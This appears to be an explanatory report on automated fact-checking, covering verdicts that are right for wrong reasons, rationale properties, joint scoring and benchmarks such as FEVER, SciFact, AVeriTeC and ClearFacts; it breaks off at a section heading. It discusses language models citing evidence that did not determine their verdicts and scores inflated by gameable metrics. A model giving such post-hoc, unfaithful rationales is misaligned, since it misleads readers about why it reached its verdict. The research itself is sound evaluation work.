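# Right Verdicts for Wrong Reasons in Automated Claim Verification

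## Verdicts, rationales and the four possible outcomes

Automated claim verification uses software, today mostly large language models, to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. The label the software assigns is the verdict. Most systems also return a rationale, which is the ground they give for the verdict, such as a few marked sentences or an explanation in prose. The verdict can be correct while the rationale is wrong.

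Take an invented claim, "The Aldmoor Bridge opened before 1900", and three sentences of evidence from an equally invented local history:

- Workers began building the Aldmoor Bridge in 1887.
- The bridge opened to traffic in May 1894.
- In 1899 the town celebrated five years of traffic across it.

Two verifiers check the claim that a bridge opened before 1900, and both return the correct verdict, "supported". One's rationale is that the bridge opened in May 1894. The other's is that construction began in 1887, so the bridge must have opened before 1900. Both score the same if only correct verdicts are counted, but the second rationale doesn't establish the claim, because a bridge can take more than thirteen years to build. The same reasoning would produce the wrong verdict for a bridge begun in 1887 and opened in 1903.

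### From claim to verdict

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection selects statements that are worth checking and that available evidence could settle, which excludes matters of taste and private experience. Evidence retrieval finds material relevant to the claim. Claim verification produces a verdict and, in many systems, a justification, which is a rationale written in prose. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a set of shared research tasks, lists five stages because it adds a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim and counts justification separately.

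The usual labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems do not check the reliability of their sources, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. In this literature, a verdict is therefore correct if it matches the reference label for the given evidence, even if that evidence is wrong. Some datasets use finer scales borrowed from journalists, such as the six grades of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, which run from "true" to "pants on fire".

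Marked evidence is the simpler form of rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support each label, so that researchers could compare a model's selection with the human one. The human selection is called a reference rationale. One of the datasets comes from FEVER, a large collection of claims to check against Wikipedia.

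Research on prose rationales starts with *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the first study of how to produce justifications automatically. It uses PolitiFact articles, whose full reports average 904 words and whose closing summaries average 89. One article checks the claim that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. PolitiFact rated it half-true, and the summary gives two main reasons: two of the world's largest blowouts took place in the United States the following year, and experts agree that far smaller spills have been devastating. The 2020 model built its explanations by picking four sentences from the full report, whereas current language models write their own.

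A marked sentence shows where the support lies but leaves the reader to work out the rest. For Guo and colleagues, a justification must also explain how the evidence bears on the claim and state any assumption it draws on. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, use the example of a claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960. One style of justification goes through the film, its director and his birth date in turn, and concludes that the claim is false because 1970 is not 1960. A summarising style gives the same facts, stating only that Christopher Nolan, born in 1970, directed the film, and leaves the reader to compare the dates.

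Eldifrawi and colleagues also sort systems by whether the justification is produced before the verdict, after it, together with it, or by a separate process. If a system writes its justification after fixing the verdict, the justification cannot have led to the verdict and can at best describe what did.

The system studied in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) returns both forms of rationale. Its model outputs a verdict, the passages it cites, a stance and a confidence for each passage, and a free-text justification. The system then keeps a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the model gave at least one passage a matching stance with a confidence of 0.6 or more; otherwise it substitutes "not enough information". This consistency check catches verdicts that the model's own reading of the passages doesn't support, but not verdicts based on a mistaken reading.

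### Four properties that studies run together

Whether a rationale is "right" depends on which of four tests researchers apply, and they often call one test by another's name. A rationale is *grounded* if the evidence it relies on supports its statements. It is *sufficient* if its statements, assuming they are true, establish the verdict. It is *human-aligned* if it gives the same reasons as the human reference, and *faithful* if it reflects what determined the model's verdict.

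The bridge keeps these apart. Suppose a human fact-checker has written, as the reference rationale, that the bridge opened in May 1894. A model might offer any of the following for its verdict of "supported":

| Rationale | Grounded | Sufficient | Human-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1894. | yes | yes | yes |
| In 1899 the town celebrated five years of traffic across it. | yes | yes | no |
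| Building began in 1887. | yes | no | no |
| Trams crossed the bridge every day in 1895. | no | yes | no |

The trams would be enough to decide the claim if they were real, but the evidence does not mention them. The anniversary is as good a reason as the fact-checker's own, even though the fact-checker did not think of it.

That fault can change a result substantially. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false claims that misrepresent a scientific study. When a model reached the correct verdict, they split its explanation into separate lines of reasoning and compared these with an expert's review. Of the 158 lines from GPT-5, which newer OpenAI models have since succeeded, 19.0% matched the expert's. The share rose to 81.6% when the researchers also accepted lines that were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. The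 higher figure calls for some caution because three language models acting as judges scored relevance and sufficiency, and GPT-5 was one of them.

The table has no column for faithfulness because the wording of a rationale cannot show whether it is faithful. Suppose the bridge's opening date was in the model's training data, and the model produced "supported" from memory, then attached the sentence about May 1894. The rationale would be grounded, sufficient and human-aligned, but it would misdescribe where the verdict came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has the capital of Germany in memory and cites a document that names Berlin. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. Telling the two apart requires an experiment, such as deleting the cited sentence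 to see whether the verdict changes.

Conversely, a rationale can faithfully report a bad reason. The verifier that cites the building date does this if it bases its verdict on building dates. Such a report is useful to anyone trying to repair the system, and Guo and colleagues accordingly hold that a justification can be good even when the verdict is wrong.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work used "faithfulness" for a document's support of an answer, which this report calls grounding. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounded" for a verdict that depends causally on the cited evidence, which this report calls faithful. DeYoung and colleagues use "sufficient" in two senses within a single paper. Human-marked snippets are sufficient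 if they are enough to make the judgement, while a model's snippets are sufficient if they are enough for that model to reach its prediction. A stray word that the model associates with "refuted" could be sufficient in the second sense, even though no person could reach the verdict from it. DeYoung and colleagues also distinguish sufficient rationales from comprehensive ones, which include all the supporting evidence. In the bridge example, the opening date is sufficient, and a comprehensive rationale would add the anniversary.

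Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that such mixing is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misstates the model's process. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree. Treating faithfulness, at least, as a yes-or-no property is therefore a simplification.

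### The joint score and its limits

Once a study has fixed its test for the rationale, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | "Supported", because the bridge opened in May 1894 | "Supported", because building began in 1887 |
| **Verdict wrong** | "Refuted", with the May 1894 opening as the reason | "Refuted", because the bridge opened in 1903 |

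Whether a right rationale can accompany a wrong verdict depends on how the rationale is tested. If a rationale passes only when it is grounded and sufficient for the model's verdict, then a passing rationale guarantees a correct verdict, as long as the reference label fits the same evidence. But a model can pass a test of evidence selection by marking the sentence with the opening date, then misread that sentence. It can also pass a test of faithfulness by accurately reporting the bad reason behind its wrong verdict.

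Verdict accuracy, *A*, is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, whatever the rationale. Rationale accuracy, *R*, is the share of all cases in which the rationale passes its test, whatever the verdict. The joint score, *J*, is the share in which both pass. Spurious correctness, *S*, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails:

*S* = 1 − *J*/*A*

A study that publishes only *A* and *R* leaves *J* open, but within limits:

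max(0, *A* + *R* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*A*, *R*)

The upper limit holds because every case that passes both tests is counted in both *A* and *R*, so *J* cannot exceed either. The lower limit follows from the share of cases that pass at least one test, which is *A* + *R* − *J*. That share cannot exceed 1, so *J* is at least *A* + *R* − 1.

With *A* at 80% and *R* at 60%, 80 of every 100 verdicts are correct and 60 rationales pass. At best, all 60 passing rationales belong to correct verdicts, so *J* is 60%. The other 20 correct verdicts lack a passing rationale, which makes *S* 25%. At worst, all 20 wrong verdicts have passing rationales and only 40 remain for the correct ones, so *J* is 40% and *S* is 50%. If verdicts and rationales passed independently of each other, *J* would be 48% and *S* 40%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a verifier that reads the evidence well should do better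 on both.

Higher verdict accuracy narrows the range of *S*, but *S* can remain high. With *A* at 95% and *R* still at 60%, *S* lies between about 37% and 42%. When *A* is 80%, *R* must reach 96% to guarantee, from *A* and *R* alone, that no more than 5% of correct verdicts are spurious.

The denominator of *R* is all cases, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Researchers who instead grade rationales only where the verdict is correct obtain *J*/*A* directly, and *S* is 1 − *J*/*A*.

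### Why few labels make lucky verdicts common

A verdict is a choice from a short list of labels, and with *k* equally frequent labels, a blind guess has a 1 in *k* chance of being right. Multiple-choice exams have the same weakness. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes to reduce it by pooling answers, so that five questions with four options each share one list of 20. This lowers the chance of guessing any one answer from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. Pooling cannot help with verdicts, because every claim already shares the same two or three labels.

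Suppose a verifier soundly resolves 60% of the claims in a balanced two-way test and guesses the remaining 40%. Half of the guesses are right, which adds 20 points. Verdict accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of the correct verdicts, 20 out of 80, are luck. More generally, a verifier that soundly resolves a share *s* of the claims has

*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

and, if the rationale for a guess always fails, *S* is the guessed part, (1 − *s*)/*k*, divided by *A*. The same verifier, with *s* at 60%, looks like this on different scales:

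| Number of labels | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 18% |
| 6 | 67% | 10% |

As a verifier gets weaker, a larger share of its correct verdicts comes from luck. If it soundly resolves only 20% of claims with two possible verdicts and guesses on the rest, it still scores 60%, and two thirds of its correct verdicts are guesses.

Asking for more than the label can make a test harder to pass by luck. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave models 300 short logical proofs, half of them correct. Random guessing would get about half the verdicts right. But a model that called a proof incorrect also had to report the first error, and since the median proof has 29 steps, a blind guess at the location would seldom succeed. A model that calls a proof correct has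 no error to locate, so the test doesn't check whether that verdict was lucky.

In practice, guesses are rarely random. When most claims have the same label, always choosing that label beats chance. The wording of a claim can also reveal its label, so *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes models that receive only the claim, to measure how accurate they can be from wording alone. Such a model may do much better than chance, but if it cited a passage, the citation could not be faithful, because no passage influenced the verdict.

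### Why the reasons matter when the verdict is right

A verdict reached by luck or from memory gives little reason to trust the next one. Deng and colleagues point out that the knowledge a model stores in training can be outdated or wrong, and that verdict accuracy cannot show whether a verifier used the evidence or its memory. Which one it used may never affect its verdicts on settled history, but it will matter for a claim about who holds an office this month.

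Readers need reasons they can check. The fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted explanations that they could verify and replicate, and that made uncertainty and missing information clear. A rationale based on the building date does not meet this need, even though the verdict is correct, because the sentence it relies on does not establish the claim.

Finally, developers use verdicts to train models, sometimes through a reward model, whose scores or preferences serve as the training signal for another model. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) show that a reward based only on the label gives 1.0 to a correct label with poor reasoning and 0 to a wrong label with good reasoning. Their own reward, which also scores the reasoning, gives these about 0.28 and 0.63 respectively. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not necessarily improve its reasons, either. In *Attributable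 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared three question-answering agents, all rewarded for correct answers, with the small 2024 model from which they were trained. They found no improvement in the faithfulness of the agents' citations, though the study could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

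## What fact-checking benchmarks score

A benchmark for claim verification consists of claims, reference labels and a rule that turns a system's output into a score. The simplest rule counts correct verdicts and ignores the reasons. Stricter rules also compare the system's evidence with evidence that people chose, and a few benchmarks grade the written justification.

### FEVER and SciFact

The FEVER dataset, from 2018, contains about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. It has two standard scores. Label accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The FEVER score counts a correct verdict only if the system also returns a complete set of the evidence sentences that annotators marked.

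Suppose annotators had marked two such evidence sets for the Aldmoor Bridge claim, the opening sentence alone and the anniversary sentence alone. A verifier that answers "supported" but returns only the building date as evidence earns credit for label accuracy but not on the FEVER score. The FEVER score therefore tests the label and rationale together, and the rationale passes if it contains the right sentences.

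A system may return up to five sentences and the bridge evidence has only three, so a verifier could return all three, base its verdict on the building date and still pass the test. The test can also be too strict. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) point out in *Ev2R* that benchmarks that accept only exact matches may reject valid evidence that nobody marked.

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to science with SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims to check against 5,183 research abstracts. For each abstract that supports or refutes a claim, annotators with scientific training marked one or more rationales, each a minimal group of sentences that together justify the label.

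SciFact's label-only score counts an abstract as correct if the annotators marked it as evidence and the system labelled it correctly. The label-plus-rationale score also requires the system's chosen sentences, at most three, to include every sentence of at least one rationale the annotators marked. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the system's abstracts counted as correct) with recall (the share of the annotators' abstracts counted as correct). The second score can never exceed the first, and any gap comes from abstracts that the system labelled correctly without finding a complete rationale.

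Three sentences is a tighter limit than five, but more than nine in ten SciFact rationales are a single sentence, so a system can usually submit three guesses for the one sentence it needs. Wadden and colleagues also define sentence-level scores, which penalise every surplus sentence. A sentence counts only if the system also selected the rest of its rationale, and the strictest version requires the correct label as well. These scores remove the advantage of submitting extra guesses, but they depend more heavily on which sentences the annotators chose, and experts can disagree about that choice.

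### Benchmarks that score the label alone

Many benchmarks score only the verdict. In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) compare eleven earlier fact-checking datasets and find that only four include written justifications. SciTab, which has none, pairs claims from scientific papers with tables and uses three labels. Checking its claims often requires several steps of reasoning over a table. A model that reads the wrong row but still reaches the correct label gets full credit, which is one reason other researchers have since marked the relevant cells.

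LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets, many of them made to check text written by language models, such as summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which builds on LLM-AggreFact, describes the task as labeling a statement "attributable" if a document supports it and "not attributable" if it doesn't. Any separate label for contradiction in the original datasets also becomes "not attributable."

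The merger hides one kind of wrong reason. For example, a verifier might check the statement that the Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1903 against a document that dates the opening to May 1894. If it overlooks the date and answers "not attributable", reasoning that the document never mentions the opening, it still gets full credit, even though the document contradicts the statement. Developers use small verifiers of this kind as reward models, so the weakness can carry over into training.

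### The AVeriTeC score, step by step

AVeriTeC contains claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined, along with evidence from the open web. It is used in a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first round.

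One of the claims is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Its reference evidence is three questions with answers, which show that total emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The reference verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", a fourth label in addition to the usual three.

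The organisers tested whether the reference evidence was sufficient to reach a verdict. One annotator wrote the questions and answers and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, independently chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the organisers dropped the claim if the verdicts differed again.

The score for a system works as follows:

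1. The system submits evidence, usually as questions and answers, and a verdict. Only the first ten pieces of evidence count.
2. A metric compares this evidence with the reference evidence and returns a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number misses the pass mark, the claim scores 0, even if the verdict is correct.
4. If the number reaches the pass mark, the claim scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
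5. The AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims.

This is again a joint score, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the metric in step 2. In 2024 that was Hungarian METEOR. METEOR measures how far the words of two texts overlap, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs submitted items with reference items, one to one, so that the total overlap is as high as possible:

*u* = (1/|*Y*|) · max ∑ METEOR(*ŷ*, *y*) · *X*(*ŷ*, *y*)

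Here *Y* is the set of reference items, the sum runs over every pair of a submitted item *ŷ* and a reference item *y*, and *X* is 1 if the two are matched and 0 otherwise. Unmatched reference items add nothing to the sum but still count in |*Y*|, which lowers the average. The pass mark was 0.25.

Word overlap proved a poor guide to the quality of evidence. In *Ev2R*, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of two pieces of evidence about how much alcohol South Africans drink. One gives the country's rank among African nations, and the other gives its consumption in litres per person. Either could help settle a comparison with other countries, but they share few words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found the opposite, worse error, in which submitted evidence contradicted the reference figures but still scored highly because the wording was similar.

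The metric could also be gamed. When the organisers submitted each of the baseline's questions three times instead of once, the baseline's evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. Members of the competing teams rated 278 samples of submitted evidence. Their ratings of how much of the reference evidence each sample covered had almost no correlation with Hungarian METEOR scores (0.005, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

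### From word overlap to atomic facts

For the second round, in 2025, the organisers replaced Hungarian METEOR with part of Ev2R, an AI judge for evidence. A language model splits the submitted and the reference evidence into atomic facts, which are short statements that it can check one at a time. It then checks each fact against the other text. Recall is the share of reference facts that the submitted evidence supports:

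recall = (number of reference facts supported by the submitted evidence) / (number of reference facts)

Recall is the share of reference facts that the submitted evidence supports, and precision is the share of submitted facts that the reference evidence supports. The shared task uses only recall so that systems aren't penalized for adding useful background that the annotators left out. A claim passes if its recall is above 0.5.

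Suppose the reference evidence for the bridge claim contains three facts: the council approved the bridge in 1885, building began in 1887, and the bridge opened in May 1894. A system submits this evidence: "The council gave its approval in 1885. Work started two years later. The bridge is made of granite." The judge finds the first two reference facts in this evidence but not the third, so recall is 2/3 and the evidence passes. Precision is also 2/3, because the reference does not mention granite, but precision does not affect the score. If the system answers "supported", it scores 1 for the claim.

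But the one fact the system missed is the fact that decides the claim. Recall gives every reference fact the same weight, so evidence can pass without being sufficient. A system that submitted only the opening date would have sufficient evidence, but its recall would be 1/3 and it would score 0.

Akhtar and colleagues validated Ev2R on the same 278 rated samples. Its full score averages two parts: a combination of precision and recall, and a small classifier's confidence in the reference label given the submitted evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full score had a correlation of 0.50 with whether the submitted evidence led human raters to the same verdict as the reference evidence. The correlation for Hungarian METEOR was −0.03.

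However, the shared task did not adopt the full scorer, and recall alone had a weaker correlation on the same question: 0.31 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.13 with Llama 3.1 70B and −0.19 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A poor choice of judge could therefore have undone the improvement.

Recall's advantage is clearer in tests where the researchers deliberately altered the evidence. Removing a significant part of it lowered recall by about 60% and ordinary METEOR by 31%. Adding redundant sentences hardly changed recall but lowered METEOR by 26%, almost as much as removing evidence did.

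Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, repeated the comparison with human ratings on 198 new samples from the second round. The correlation was about 0.40 for coverage of the reference evidence and 0.24 for relevance to the claim. This is a large improvement on the earlier near-zero correlation, but even 0.40 leaves more than four fifths of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

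### Why 63% and 33% are not comparable

The winning AVeriTeC score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33.17% in 2025, but the organisers changed three things between those years, so the drop does not by itself show that systems got worse.

In 2025 the organisers introduced a new metric and pass mark. They also replaced the 2,214 older test claims with 1,000 claims from 2024, a larger share of which were numerical. All the 2025 systems did badly on numerical claims. Most of the leading teams in 2024 had used large commercial models such as GPT-4o, but in 2025 the organisers required every system to run on openly available models and a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, and to average no more than a minute per claim.

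The 2024 results may also have been somewhat too high. For some claims, the documents the organisers supplied included a professional fact-check of the claim itself, so a system could have found the answer there.

Part of this can be untangled, because the organisers also scored the 2025 submissions with the old metric. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, reprint both sets of scores. Three of the 2025 systems descend from 2024 entries, which gives the following comparison:

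| System | 2024 claims, old metric | 2025 claims, old metric | 2025 claims, new metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| HUMANE | 57% | 45% | 27% |
| 2025 baseline, a smaller version of HUMANE's 2024 system | 57% | 50% | 20% |

Scores drop by 7 to 12 points from the first column to the second because of the combined effect of the new claims, the computing limits and any changes the teams made to their systems. They drop by a further 8 to 30 points from the second column to the third, and this is due to the metric alone, since the submissions are identical. The new metric doesn't lower every team's score, as another team, Yellow Flash, rose from 16% to 25%.

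The computing limits may have mattered less than one would expect. When the organisers replaced the winning system's much smaller open model with GPT-4o, the score fell from 33% to 27%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this is only a rough check.

The change of metric also changed how systems ranked. Of the seven systems in Ullrich and Drchal's table, the baseline scores highest under the old metric and lowest under the new one. Their own system, AIC CTU, rose from third in 2024 to first in 2025 with no major change except a smaller, newer language model. They were surprised to win, and attribute the rise partly to the new scoring and partly to giving the model long passages instead of single sentences. Human raters also ranked AIC CTU's evidence first for coverage, which supports its first place under the new metric.

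### The 2026 task with images

The 2026 round moved to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455 on 352 test claims, compared with 0.1136 for the baseline.

A system earns credit for a claim only if it reaches an evidence recall of 0.3 and gives the correct verdict. An AI judge compares the text of each piece of evidence with the reference evidence. If the reference includes an image, the judge also rates the similarity of the two images from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match.

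| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,214, text | 1,000, text | 352, text and images |
| Evidence metric | Hungarian METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall with image check |
| Pass mark | 0.25 | above 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Commercial models | allowed | not allowed when running on the test | allowed |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

The 2026 figure is therefore not evidence that scores have recovered from 33%. The pass mark is lower, the claims are of a different kind, and the leading teams could again use commercial models. HUMANE, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

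The metric also seems to have been less reliable than the year before. Its correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For evidence from HUMANE, the winning team, the correlation was only 0.06, so the automatic grading was close to uninformative. HUMANE had submitted only text, which the raters often considered enough, but the automatic judge compared it with references that sometimes included images.

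### Passing the evidence test and using the evidence

A score of this kind shows that a system returned certain evidence and a correct verdict, but not that the evidence led to the verdict.

A system that answered "refuted" to every claim in the 2025 test set would have a verdict accuracy of 71.9%, because that is the share of claims with that label. If its evidence passed on half of the claims, regardless of label, its AVeriTeC score would be about 36%, which is higher than the winner's. No team did this, but Akhtar and colleagues note in the 2025 report that systems gain by leaning towards "refuted" as long as their evidence is adequate. In 2024 one team, Papelo, prevented its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", because its model predicted those rare labels too often. The share of refuted claims is higher in the 2026 test set, at 78.1%.

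In the 2025 human evaluation, raters decided which verdict a system's evidence supported before they rated that evidence, and the organisers compared their answers with the system's own verdicts. When the raters chose "supported" or "refuted", the system agreed about 80% of the time. When they found the evidence insufficient, the system agreed only 24% of the time and answered "supported" or "refuted" 70% of the time. In the 2024 evaluation, which covered a different set of systems, the last figure was 72%.

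Some of those unsupported verdicts will have matched the reference label, making them right verdicts without a sufficient basis. The published comparison does not show how many, because it does not separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, or evidence that passed the threshold from evidence that failed. Although the samples were small, the figures do establish that systems often give verdicts that their evidence does not support.

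The metric compares a system's answers only with the reference answers, not with the web pages the system cites, so an answer that matches the reference can pass even if the cited page does not support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore examined the four leading systems of 2024 by hand, taking 20 answers from each that an automatic check had failed to confirm. The cited documents supported all 20 of the winner's answers, which were direct extracts, and 19, 17 and 12 of the answers from the next three teams.

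The score also doesn't distinguish evidence a system found from knowledge its model already had. Two of the 2026 teams, HUMANE and AIC CTU, had a model write questions and answers in a single step, and Cao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the answers came from the retrieved documents or from the model's memory. They compared scores on claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. If the answers came from memory, scores should be lower on the later claims. HUMANE's score rose from 53% to 73%, but only 22 claims were that recent, and evidence may be easier to find for recent events.

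### Grading the justification itself

A benchmark can also compare the system's written justification with one written by a person. AVeriTeC includes human justifications, but the 2024 task did not require systems to produce any. AVerImaTeC does require them and grades them with Ev2R, though the grade does not affect the ranking. Counting it would widen the gap between the top two teams. HUMANE got credit for 192 of the 352 claims and ADA-AGGR for 189, while their justification scores were 0.56 and 0.43.

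TSVer, a benchmark by Strong and Vlachos, scores justifications as well as verdict accuracy. It contains 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and 400 time series to check them against, on subjects such as emissions and economic growth. One group of annotators chose the relevant series and years, and a second group then wrote a justification for the verdict. GPT-4o proposed up to five statements about the figures, which the second group could use after checking them.

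The choice of years can decide the verdict. For a claim by Boris Johnson about British emissions and growth, the annotators used the period from 1990 to 2020, which includes the first year of the pandemic. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a period ending in 2019 and labeled the claim supported. A benchmark that scores only labels would mark this verdict wrong, but it would miss the difference in years if both periods led to the same label.

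To grade a justification, a language model splits it and the human one into atomic facts and checks how far they agree, as Ev2R does for evidence. These are the results for four of the seven models, of which OpenAI and Google have since succeeded theirs:

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Justification score (Ev2R) | Justification score (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 47.4 | 30.3 |
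| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 46.5 | 26.1 |
| Mistral Large | 62.1% | 40.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.4% | 44.0 | 31.4 |

Only four correct verdicts separate the first three models on the 280 test claims, but Mistral Large's justifications score much lower than those of the other two. Of the last two models, Llama 3.3 is less accurate, but its justifications score higher. METEOR ranks Mistral Large first and GPT-5.2 last, so here too the choice of metric can reverse the order.

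The justification score measures whether a rationale is human-aligned, so a model that reasoned from the data in a different but equally good way would lose marks. Strong and Vlachos report the score as an average, separately from accuracy and with no pass mark, so the table does not show how many of Gemini's correct verdicts had a bad justification.

### What ClearFacts leaves unchecked

Any comparison of verdicts also depends on correct reference labels. Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact and the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, for wrong or ambiguous labels. The cleaned benchmark, ClearFacts, scores only verdicts.

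Having people read every item would have been expensive, so the researchers used language models to narrow down which items people needed to read. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, all since replaced by newer models) each gave a verdict and a rationale for every item. If all four verdicts matched the existing label, as they did for about 60% of the items, or some 1,050, the item went straight into ClearFacts.

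For the remaining 40%, at least one model disagreed with the label. Three AI judges then assessed the dissenting model's rationale. One checked whether it covered every part of the statement, another whether it led logically to the verdict, and the third whether each step was justified. The researchers called this last property "faithfulness", but it concerns whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it determined the verdict. If any judge objected, the researchers kept the item with its original label. If all three approved, people inspected the item.

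This left 344 items for human inspection. The inspectors found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, dropped from second place to fifth on the cleaned data.

Under this procedure, then, someone inspects a rationale only when its verdict disagrees with the label. This is a sensible way to save effort when looking for mislabelled items, but it misses two kinds of problem.

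The first is a label error that the models share. For example, a document might say only that work on the Aldmoor Bridge began in 1887, while the statement to be checked is that the bridge opened before 1900. The correct label is "not attributable". If the original annotator and all four models chose "attributable", the item would enter ClearFacts with the wrong label. Ambiguous items would also enter if the models happened to agree on them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain among the items nobody inspected, though their preliminary experiments suggested that such errors are few.

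The second problem is that even when the label is correct, the models' four matching verdicts could rest on bad reasons, and no step in the procedure would reveal this. The researchers had the rationales for all of the roughly 1,050 unanimous items, so they could have estimated how often this happens from a modest random sample. If people had read one model's rationales for 100 randomly chosen items and found nothing wrong, the researchers could have concluded with 95% confidence that the model's rate of spurious correctness on the unanimous items was below about 3%.

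## Tests against evidence marked by people

To test whether a model's rationale matches a human one, researchers compare the model's evidence with evidence that people have marked. This works best when the evidence comes in units a program can count, such as sentences or table cells, because the comparison then needs no AI judge.

### What annotators mark

Annotators usually have to mark as little as possible, because they could otherwise avoid omissions by marking everything. In SciFact, Wadden and colleagues required only that each minimal group of sentences be enough for an expert to judge the claim when reading those sentences in the context of the abstract. In *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, which describes a shared task on tables from scientific articles, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) explain the minimum with a practical test. If all the unmarked cells were blurred out, a person should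 still reasonably be able to tell whether the table supports or refutes the statement.

A claim often has more than one minimal set of evidence. One SciFact claim is that antibiotics, by altering the gut's bacteria, reduce resistance to the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Either of two sentences in the abstract is enough to establish this. SciFact's annotators had to mark every such set, called a rationale, and 443 of the 995 pairs of a claim and an evidence abstract have two or three. Wang and colleagues likewise stored every minimal set of table cells and scored a system against whichever set gave it the highest score.

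When the evidence is a longer passage, annotators must also decide where it begins and ends. *RIGOURATE* (2026) used language models rather than people to select passages from scientific papers. The models usually agreed on the core evidence but differed in how much surrounding text to include.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose the local history of the Aldmoor Bridge also contains a table of traffic counts:

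| Year | Carts per day | Walkers per day | Tolls per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 210 | 900 | £4 |
| 1897 | 240 | 850 | £5 |
| 1899 | 300 | 980 | £6 |

The claim is that more carts crossed the bridge each day in 1899 than in 1895. With the headings and years visible, an annotator needs to mark only two cells, 210 and 300. Precision (here, the share of the model's cells that the annotator also marked) and recall (the share of the annotator's cells that the model found) combine into F1:

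F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three possible selections score as follows:

| Cells the model marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enough to settle the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 50% | 67% | no |
| 210, 240, 300 | 67% | 100% | 80% | yes |
| all nine figures | 22% | 100% | 36% | yes |

F1 therefore measures agreement with the annotator, not sufficiency. Some studies accept any selection with an F1 of at least 50%. At that threshold, a model that finds every reference cell can mark up to three times as many cells as the annotator did, and a model that marks no wrong cells can miss two thirds of the reference cells.

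### How far annotators agree

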